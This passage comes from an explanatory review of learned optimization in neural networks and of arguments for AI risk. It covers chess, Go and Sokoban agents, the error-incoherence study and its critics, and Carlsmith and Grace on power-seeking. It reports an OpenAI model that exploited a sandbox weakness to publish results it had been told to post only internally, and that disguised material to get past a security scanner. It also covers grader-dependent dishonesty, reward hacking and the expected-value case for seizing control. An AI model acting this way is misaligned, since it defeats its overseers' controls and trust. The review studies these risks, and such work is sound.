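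In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search, in the sense of making several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for such values and did not find them. They also found that the levels on which extra time helped were not the ones on which A*, a standard search program, had to examine the most positions. The later work doesn't contradict this conclusion. It found that pieces of path compete square by square, but found no step that compares the total value of complete plans. It is partly a matter of definition whether a strength that depends on how paths grow counts as an "explicitly represented" objective. The account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square can needlessly change the plan.

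### Hand-built search in chess

In systems such as AlphaZero, programmers wrote the search themselves. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program built on the same design, combines a trained network with a procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who will win from each position the search reaches. The search visits promising moves more often, and the program plays the most-visited move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

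The search also provides the network's training objective. If the search visits move A 200 times and move B 600 times, training pushes the network to give A a probability of 25% and B 75%. The network has to predict the search's outcome without running it. It could do this by recognizing patterns or by learning to look ahead on its own.

Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that a network able to play chess well without hand-built search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The network in the chess engine Leela is a good test of this idea, because it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess even when the engine's search is switched off and the network evaluates each position only once.

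### Learned look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network without the search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when choosing the first move.

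Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity for one square from the altered board's run into the puzzle's run. Copying the activity for the third move's landing square in a middle layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square unsurprisingly mattered too. Among the other 61 squares, even the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

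They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe trained on the network identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. Together these results are strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but they show much less about ordinary play because the puzzles were unusually hard.

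Search requires a network to compare several lines of play, not just look ahead along one. Jenner and colleagues state that they did not test for this. Cruz (2025) investigated it in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network rated two first moves about equally good. Disturbing the square of the third move on one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it compares the two. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. The study could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

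*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the activity of a newer Leela network into *features*, patterns that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". For each of the network's two top-rated moves, it lists the 100 most influential features. On average, the two lists shared only 7% of their combined features, though this was more than the 0.17% expected by chance. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely separately and in parallel.

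That differs from the hand-built search, which uses the results of examining one move to choose which to examine next. A network that passes each position through a fixed number of layers can do little of this step-by-step search. The Leela results are good evidence of learned look-ahead and some evidence of comparison, but they don't reveal an explicit objective that the network uses to compare. Sandmann and colleagues showed that later layers sometimes override a winning move found by look-ahead, so look-ahead doesn't always determine the move.

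### Learning from examples in the input

Transformers may also optimize something other than moves. Suppose a transformer reads the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and has to predict the number that goes with 3. The rule is y = w · x, but w changes from one input to the next, so the network can't store it in its parameters. It could start with w = 0 and improve the guess by gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors:

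w ← w + 0.1 · [1 · (2 − w · 1) + 2 · (4 − w · 2)]

The guess for w goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2, the value that gives the right answer of 6. A network that computed these guesses as it read would be running its own learning algorithm while its parameters stayed the same. It would also be a learned optimizer, with possible values of w as its options and the error on the examples as its internal objective.

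According to Taufeeque and colleagues, von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers do perform linear regression on their input in this way. Correct predictions alone can't prove this, because the formula w = (1 · 2 + 2 · 4) / (1² + 2²) = 2 gives the same answer in one step with no search. Jenner and colleagues point out that such work has mostly used simple tasks and networks trained specifically for research. Even if the account is right, an optimizer of this kind only fits a number to the examples in its input. It does not plan for anything outside that input, so evidence of one gives little support to worries about systems that resist being switched off.

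### Planning in language models

Language models can search in text that people can read. A model working on a hard problem may write down an approach, find that it fails, and try another. Bush and colleagues compare how the Sokoban network revises its plans with the self-correction that appeared in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by RL. Unlike with AlphaZero, nobody programmed the steps of this search. The model also stores its intermediate results as text and reads them back, whereas Leela's look-ahead happens within a single pass through the network.

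Researchers can inspect the text, but it may leave out what drives the model's choice, as the tests of reasoning about graders showed. The goal of the search also usually comes from the prompt, so we learn very little about whether a model pursues its training objective by watching it try five ways to prove a theorem.

There is also some evidence that models plan without writing their plans out. Jenner and colleagues cite work by Pal and colleagues showing that probes can partly predict later words from a language model's activity at earlier ones. That work did not focus on whether the model uses this information to choose its next word, the question the Leela experiments addressed. Taufeeque and colleagues mention further studies of how language models anticipate later text in poetry and in simple block-stacking problems, but consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear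 to reason, internally optimize a goal.

### Changing the objective

The clearest proof of a learned optimizer would be to find its objective, change it, and show that the same search then optimizes for the new one. This is easy with hand-built search. For example, a programmer can reverse the sign of the values that guide AlphaZero's search, and the program will search for losing moves.

The experiments on trained networks have not given a network a new goal. In Sokoban, the researchers changed the agent's plan and the agent followed the new one, but they didn't change its goal. In one chess position, Lin and colleagues edited the activity of Leela's network as if a black rook defended a pawn that it didn't defend. The probability of a checkmating capture on that square fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The edit changed how the network represented the board, and the network's choice changed sensibly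 as a result, but the edit left winning as the better outcome. Anthropic's suppression of a language model's representation of its grader, described in the previous section, comes closer to changing a goal, because that representation may be part of what the model aims at. But the suppression removed an influence on the model without giving it a new goal.

The Sokoban network would be well suited to the full test, because researchers know which connections start the backward paths at the targets. They could alter these connections so that the paths start from other squares, such as the corners. If the network then planned efficient routes to the corners, avoiding walls and dead ends as before, its goal would be separate from its method of search. If its planning failed, the goal and the method would be too closely linked to change separately.

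## Whether errors are systematic or scattered

Changing a network's goal is difficult, but its mistakes are easy to collect, and they offer some evidence about what it pursues. A delivery robot with the wrong address should go to the same wrong house every time, while one with no stable destination should end up somewhere different on each trip. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun behaved like the robot with the wrong address.

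In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured whether language models' errors are more often systematic or scattered. The work came out of a research program at Anthropic.

### Splitting the error

The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. *Error incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its results vary but are right on average.

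For coding tasks, they scored each test of the code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a test with probability p, then

error = 1 − p,  bias² = (1 − p)²,  variance = p(1 − p)

Two models can each pass 60% of the time on a set of ten tests but fail in different patterns. Model A always passes the same six tests and fails the other four, while Model B passes each test 60% of the time.

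| | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but accuracy does not show that rerunning the model often fixes B's failures and never fixes A's.

On tasks like these, the measure gives the same score to a model that fails a test with a different bug every time and one that always writes the same bug. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version based on the probabilities of all the options, which does detect a change from one wrong answer to another.

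### Longer reasoning, more scatter

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample. The researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable, but it shows that a single answer can be weak evidence of whether a model wants to survive.

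Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and this held across models and kinds of task. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

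This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter. A model split between two answers may write more and also be less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. With o4-mini on science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If Model B's results behaved this way, averaging eight of them would reduce its variance from 0.24 to 0.03 and leave its squared bias at 0.16. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

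On easy general-knowledge questions, errors were less incoherent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy.

The paper also includes a survey from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), an essay by Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. He asked scientists he knew to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by either intelligence or coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the scientists disagreed widely about what was coherent. He points out that people may also see incoherence in plans they don't understand. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people use the word than of how AI models fail.

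All these tasks had a known right answer or a preferred one, so they leave out much of what earlier sections described. Hägele and colleagues note that bias can arise because a model deviates from its training objective or because that objective deviates from what the designers intended. They believe the second cause hardly mattered in their tasks, but it was the main problem in the CoastRunners boat race.

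### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

One experiment in the paper tests whether a network learns the right target before it learns to reach it reliably. The researchers wrote a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical surface shaped like a long, narrow valley. They recorded 20,000 of the program's paths and trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. The transformers wrote each number digit by digit, as a language model would.

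The researchers then had each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The network predicted each step from the position it had just reached, so small errors could build up. Larger networks followed the original program's path for longer and finished closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so a growing share of the remaining error was scatter. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

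Variance has a different meaning here. The networks always chose their most probable output, so they would take the same path every time from a given starting point. The scatter must therefore come from differences between starting points. A network that always stopped a little short of the lowest point, whichever side it came from, would apparently count as scattered, even though it made the same mistake every time. The networks also learned by copying steps toward a single target, so they had no rival goal to pick up, whereas agents in CoinRun could learn to run right.

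### The dispute over the measure

In February 2026, a writer using the name RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, among other objections, that error incoherence is a ratio, so a system that makes hardly any errors can still have a high score. For a single coding test, variance divided by error is p, the probability of passing, so a model that passes every test 99% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.99. By this measure it is far more incoherent than Model B, although it fails one fortieth as often.

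The ratio doesn't account for the finding about longer reasoning. If a model has the same chance of passing every test, its error incoherence falls as the tests get harder, but in the experiments it rose on the longer tasks, where the models generally did worse.

RobertM also argues that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias caused by another goal. The small networks in the imitation experiment missed the lowest point because they were bad at arithmetic, not because they had a different goal. This seems right, and it weakens the paper's repeated inference from more bias to a wrong goal. He also thinks the results lean against the claim that larger models are more incoherent. For example, incoherence fell with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on four of five groups of questions.

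One of the paper's authors agreed with some of these points and said that "coherence" had been a confusing name and "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He argued that a model whose few errors are scattered is in a much better position than one whose errors are consistent, because any unwanted goal it pursues won't persist across copies of the model or over time.

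That argument assumes that scattered results rule out a steady aim. The late o3 checkpoint described earlier usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and rarely when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who pooled the two sets of runs without knowing about these beliefs would see the model break its promise about half the time, apparently at random. Scatter can also be the best strategy. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that in many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, an ideal player has to vary its moves unpredictably.

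In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" where the original abstract had "incoherence". They still state in the abstract that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, and they still expect advanced AI to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They changed the blog post more. They originally presented the results there as evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and now call them "a piece of evidence". They also acknowledge in the post that the method can reveal little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

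### When a model represents the better move but makes a worse one

Counting a model's errors doesn't explain what causes them. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In one task, the model had to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid. It could see only the squares next to it, but its prompt kept a record of what it had already seen. The models reached the goal on between 13% and 58% of the maps. They often got stuck going back and forth between the same squares, and the smallest model did this at least once in 81% of its runs.

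The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict how far from the goal the model would be after each possible move, given what it had seen so far. They then checked whether the model chose the move with the shortest predicted distance.

| Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
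| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

For every model, the probe found the best move in more than 95% of the cases where the model chose a worse one. In a simulated online shop, where the probe had to pick the better of two products, the model was wrong and the probe right on 40% to 44% of all decisions. The opposite happened on 8% to 13%.

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract the information from the model's activity. It doesn't show that the model does this calculation or compares its options this way. The researchers trained the probe on the correct distances, so it learned to combine information that the model itself may never have combined.

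To test whether the information affects the model's choices, the researchers altered the model's activity. Pushing the activity in the direction the probe reads had little consistent effect. They then measured how the activity normally changes when a move becomes better or worse, for example because a square is blocked instead of free. Pushing the later layers in the direction of that change made the models favor better moves more reliably. On 100 new maps, the smallest model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and the others gained 6 and 9 percentage points. The method also replaced moves into known obstacles, which may account for some of the improvement.

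The models' activity contained useful information about the goal, but that information often didn't determine what they did. Arghal and colleagues attributed many of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves in larger mazes to an inaccurate internal map. On these small grids, the probes could read the map very accurately, and the model still made mistakes. In both studies the goal came from the prompt, not from training. But a model that walks back and forth between two squares is repeating the same mistake without any sign that its goal is to reach those squares.

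### Superhuman Go programs with a hole in their play

The board game Go provides an older example of a consistent failure without a wrong goal. Players take turns placing stones, and a player captures an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best programs, built like AlphaZero, have played far better than any human for years.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then tricks it into letting the ring be captured, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps per move, though 64 are enough for superhuman play. It could win even when KataGo used 10 million steps. One of the researchers learned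 the trick and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe. It was trained to win and its search looks for winning moves, so a different goal is not a plausible explanation for this mistake. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, KataGo's developer suggests that such rings are too rare in the games KataGo plays against itself for it to learn about them properly. Because KataGo repeats the same mistake, most of this error would count as bias under the method of Hägele and colleagues.

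The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The resulting program defended well against the original attack, but a new version of the trick won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 search steps per move.
- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games at 512 steps, after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
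- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, which fell for the trick too.

Researchers also found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. People can easily learn to avoid every version of the ring trick, but each defended program had learned to handle only some.

KataGo remains hard to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, according to a South Korean news report by Kang (2026). The Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) reports that Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He won the second game by protecting this lead, without any trick.

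A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), he said that messy, senseless-looking moves draw the program into losing, and that this can work even when the program starts with nine extra stones. The site gives no game records, so the 2024 experiments are much better evidence of how reliably such tricks work.

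## The argument from present systems to more capable ones

A flaw in KataGo's play costs it a game of Go. Many writers on AI risk expect the flaws of more capable systems to cost far more, and they treat today's failures as an early sign of this. Their argument is easier to assess as five premises:

1. Training selects systems for high scores on objectives that leave out part of what people want.
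2. The resulting systems already find unwanted ways to score well.
3. More capable systems will be able to find more of them.
4. Designers will not close the gaps in their objectives in time.
5. Once systems have enough power, the remaining gaps will lead to catastrophe.

Stuart Russell has argued for most of this. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites his line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which sums up why Russell expects a machine with even a harmless objective to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is more cautious. He observes that "systems optimizing for imperfect proxies often behave in unintended ways", and expects the problem to grow as systems find solutions that people can't anticipate. But his own six-step argument for catastrophe concerns a narrower danger, that of systems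 seeking power over people because something is wrong with their objectives. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022.

Someone can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion is unlikely. If each of five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Carlsmith put the probability of his first step, that people will be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 at a feasible cost, at about 65%. His original overall estimate of 5% therefore implies about an 8% chance that the other five steps hold if the first one does. However, refuting one premise would not prove AI safe, because a catastrophe could happen in another way.

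### Objectives that developers keep changing

Developers often revise their objectives. OpenAI, for example, removed the reward that had made its models mention goblins often, and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Worrying about systems that optimize a fixed objective may therefore seem odd.

But a system in use keeps what it learned from the old objective until someone retrains or replaces it, and the new objective will be incomplete too. Revision helps when people notice a problem before it does much damage. So the objection is more about whether designers can revise objectives in time than about whether those objectives are incomplete.

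A better objection is that the premise is too weak to support the rest of the argument. Carlsmith counts hand-written rules, clicks, human ratings and even plain English instructions as proxies, since any of them may lack the information a system needs to behave as intended in a new situation. With a definition this broad, the premise is almost certainly true, but it implies little about harm, because a proxy might go wrong only in situations that never arise. The argument needs proxies that depart from what people intend in ways that matter in practice.

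### Why less cheating is hard to interpret

Plenty of evidence shows that systems find unwanted ways to score. Besides the CoastRunners boat, Carlsmith mentions a simulated hand that people trained by rating its attempts to grasp an object. It learned to move so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Another agent's reward for picking up apples depended on where certain blocks were, and it learned to tamper with the blocks. He grants that such faults are generally easy to fix in weak systems that face a narrow range of situations.

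Turner's argument against treating reward as the goal doesn't refute this premise, which doesn't require that a system care about its score. A more serious challenge is that the newest models from some developers cheat least, which suggests that scoring by unwanted means may be a temporary problem.

Unfortunately, a model that follows its grader would also look better as grading improves. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Carlsmith similarly argues that a developer who penalizes the lies it catches may teach a model to avoid only the lies that people can detect.

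To distinguish a model that is honest throughout from one that only avoids detection, researchers need a test in which the model believes that nobody will check its work. Suppose the honest model cheats in 1% of such runs and the other cheats in 30%. The probability of seeing no cheating in 20 runs is then 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 for the honest model and 0.7²⁰ = 0.0008 for the other, so this result favors honesty by about 1,000 to 1. In an ordinary test where both cheat in 1% of runs, the same result would favor neither. Such a test is hard to design because current models often suspect that they are being tested.

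Even a model that only follows a good grader is an improvement for most users, because it writes honest code whenever it predicts that someone will check it. The remaining worry is work that people can't check, and they are likely to delegate more of it as systems become more capable.

### A model that keeps trying

Carlsmith expects more trouble from more capable systems mainly because they can find solutions that people would not have thought of. People value AI for this ability, but it also makes it hard to foresee how a system will satisfy a flawed objective. Pan and colleagues saw this in simulation, where some larger networks switched abruptly to harmful strategies that smaller ones had not used.

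OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes something similar in a general-purpose model that the company was using internally. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside it.

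In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its work. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

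In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the material the scanner was looking for. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

Persistence matters even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If an attempt has a probability p of finding a weakness, and attempts are independent, then

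P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), a model that gives up after ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and one that makes 300 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. In practice, a model may do better because it learns from its failures, or it may never succeed because there is no weakness to find. Even so, a barrier that stopped earlier models can fail against a new one that is no more likely to succeed on each attempt but makes more of them.

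These incidents offer only anecdotal support for the third premise. OpenAI gives no rates, and it did not compare two models that differed only in how long they kept trying. The goal came from the task, as in most tests of language models, so the incidents don't show that the model was pursuing its training objective. Some of the misbehavior may have come from forgetting instructions rather than from determination. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. Forgetting can't explain the scanner case, because the model described the obstacle while getting around it.

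A system that is better at finding unwanted strategies also won't necessarily use them more, as the low cheating rate of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. And some tasks have few strategies left to find. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), points out that no machine can beat the best people at tic-tac-toe by the rules, and that AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. The premise is most convincing for open-ended work in complex settings, where nobody can list all the possible strategies in advance.

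### The dispute over perfect optimizers

The argument rests partly on theory about what happens when optimization is taken to its limit, such as the omitted-values theorem. Real training stops far short of that limit, so it is unclear how well the theory applies to real systems.

AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo argued about this in 2020, in a comment thread that began with Shah's objections to an essay by James Fodor (Aird, 2020). The essay reassessed the risks from AI and pandemics in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Shah held that a perfect optimizer with a fixed specification, trained in the real world, would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. He wanted a better argument for safety than that current optimizers are imperfect, since future ones will presumably be better.

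Ngo agreed that perfect optimizers would be dangerous, but he thought they were a different kind of thing from anything training produces. He compared Shah's argument to a warning against building bigger bombs because a big enough bomb would form a black hole. The warning may be true, but it has little to do with why actual bombs are dangerous. Shah replied that if he knew bombs turned into black holes at some unknown size, he would see that as a good reason to stop making them bigger.

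Ngo's best example is an image classifier. Gradient descent is already far better than any person at finding parameters for a neural network. Even if it were many times better, a network trained with it on a standard set of small labeled pictures would memorize the pictures long before it learned anything that could make it dangerous. In theory, a perfect optimizer could lower any system's loss, including an image classifier's, by tampering with the computer that records it, yet hardly anyone is afraid of image classifiers. The danger must therefore depend on more than how good the optimizer is. It must also depend on things such as how much the system knows about the world and what it can do there.

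This seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from theorems about perfect optimizers. Shah's position doesn't depend entirely on perfection, however. He said he would make the same claims about systems significantly better than people at pursuing goals, whatever the source of that ability. That is a more realistic worry, but the theorems don't show that training will produce such systems, so experiments have to settle that question. Experiments have already shown that optimization far from perfect can make results worse, as it did when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical questions, though the harm was minor.

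### A capable system with some other goal

Another argument for concern does not depend on a system faithfully optimizing its training objective. Even if the objective captured everything the designers wanted, training checks only how a system behaves, so a capable system could learn some other goal and be just as dangerous. Ngo considered this the stronger argument, and Shah was worried about both.

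The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun had learned a goal of this kind. Carlsmith describes an older example from an experiment by Ackley and Littman, in which simulated creatures evolved among trees that hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to the trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave.

This argument replaces the first two premises and keeps the other three, so different evidence counts. Cheating on a test is barely relevant, because a cheating model is scoring well on the objective as written. CoinRun is directly relevant, but the goal there was simple, and more varied training largely removed the problem. The danger would also require a goal that stays the same across situations. Scattered errors like those Hägele and colleagues measured are mild evidence against such goals in current language models, although a consistent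 goal can also produce varied behavior.

### Can designers keep up?

Developers have strong reasons to fix misbehavior. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a system that misunderstands its instructions or immediately tries to hack its reward is of little use to anyone, and even careless companies test their products. OpenAI, for example, paused access to its persistent model, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows all of the model's work and can interrupt it. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

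This is encouraging, although OpenAI was judging its own work and published no figures. The episode also shows how correction can fall short. The tests OpenAI ran before letting staff use the model had not caught these failures. The company quickly closed the model's unauthorized submission to the contest, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This leak only helped other researchers, but a developer would be equally unable to take back a dangerous discovery.

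Carlsmith calls such early failures "warning shots" and gives three reasons they may not be enough. A fix may correct the behavior that people observed but leave the underlying objective unchanged. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehavior people would catch, so visible failures could become rarer whether or not anyone has solved the problem. And some developers may continue anyway, for profit or to keep up with competitors. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

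Carlsmith also mentions several historical cases that are more hopeful. Accidents at nuclear plants led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power, perhaps less than they should have. People have also refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. A frightening but limited AI failure might lead to similar restraint.

His second reason makes the premise hard to test. If frequent failures show that designers are falling behind, and rare failures show that systems are hiding their faults, then no failure rate could count against the premise. It remains testable only if researchers have evidence that could reveal hidden faults, such as measurements of a model's internal activity or results from tests it doesn't recognize as tests.

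Timing matters at least as much as skill. OpenAI could pause its model because few people were using it and nothing important depended on it. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees more intelligent than people and can get them to design vaccines by offering food and entertainment. During a pandemic, governments would find it very hard not to use the chimpanzees, even knowing that they might seize power given the chance. Similarly, a developer may find a fault in a useful system when nobody wants to switch it off.

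### How goal-directed is dangerous?

The last premise requires a jump from harm to catastrophe. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an AI system that manages an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. That could do serious but limited harm. The system would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted removal from the grid.

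Carlsmith expects that kind of behavior from systems that plan, have problematic objectives and understand what power would do for them, because power helps with almost any objective. This hypothesis is called *instrumental convergence*. A simple example comes from a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of AI agents. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. Carlsmith notes that it isn't clear how much these agents planned. The designers also weren't trying to discourage the agents from taking control of objects, whereas the developers of a commercial system would.

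Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, thinks the argument relies on two meanings of "goal-directed". A *utility maximizer* always does whatever is best by one fixed measure, and for many such measures it would have a reason to control everything it could. But doing this perfectly takes more computation than any physical system can manage, so real systems only approximate it to some degree. They range roughly from a thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by funding research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire.

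Grace argues that many possible systems fall short of being strong maximizers, including what she calls *weak pseudo-agents*, which make some result much more likely without searching for new ways to achieve it. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following an enormous number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and it would have no tendency to seek power. Customers may even prefer such systems for their predictability if strong maximizers often surprise their owners, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

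One reply is that systems with inconsistent preferences will tend to correct them and so become more like maximizers. Grace doubts that this is reliable. Her example is a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are as circular as before.

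Carlsmith's argument requires less than utility maximization. A system qualifies if we can predict its behavior well by supposing that it uses a model of the world to make plans toward an objective. The objective can be complicated and change with circumstances. He admits that this is one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead, because it's easy to call a system a planner in a weak sense and then expect it to behave like a planner in a strong one. So Grace and Carlsmith largely agree about where the weak point is.

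Grace guessed in 2022 that the systems of the time were more like her rule-following robot. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a way past a barrier. It was searching for a new way to achieve a result, so on that task it was more than a weak pseudo-agent. It was still far from the mining empire, because it was trying to finish an assigned task and OpenAI does not report that it resisted the pause.

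### Dangerous plans without an agent

Dangerous plans could also come from systems that aren't agents. Suppose a company asks a language model for the fastest way to end a drug shortage. The model has no goals and only writes text, but it has become very good at writing plans that work. If the fastest plan includes a step whose harm the company doesn't recognize, the company will cause that harm by following the plan. On this view, the danger comes from a powerful search for effective plans, whoever carries them out.

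Carlsmith excludes systems that only write plans from his main argument, since they don't choose their output to achieve something. But in a footnote he sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention goals. He considers a system that brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complex situations. If we should expect it to do the same in a new situation where gaining power would help, then we should expect it to gain power there. He finds this version less convincing if developers selected the system for bringing about the outcome without visibly seeking power.

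An AI system that only writes plans is probably less dangerous than one that acts, because people can compare its plans with others, ask experts about them, and stop halfway through carrying them out. That protection weakens as plans become too complicated to check, or as companies let software carry them out automatically, which mostly removes the difference between a planner and an agent.

### When seeking power would pay

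Even a system with a clear goal would not always try to take control. Grace notes that ruling the universe would help her a little in finding romance, but would take an absurd amount of effort. Carlsmith similarly observes that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars.

A small calculation shows what these examples have in common. Suppose a system achieves a value of c by cooperating with people, w if it takes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. If it maximizes expected value, it will try when its chance of success, p, satisfies

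p · w > c, or p > c / w

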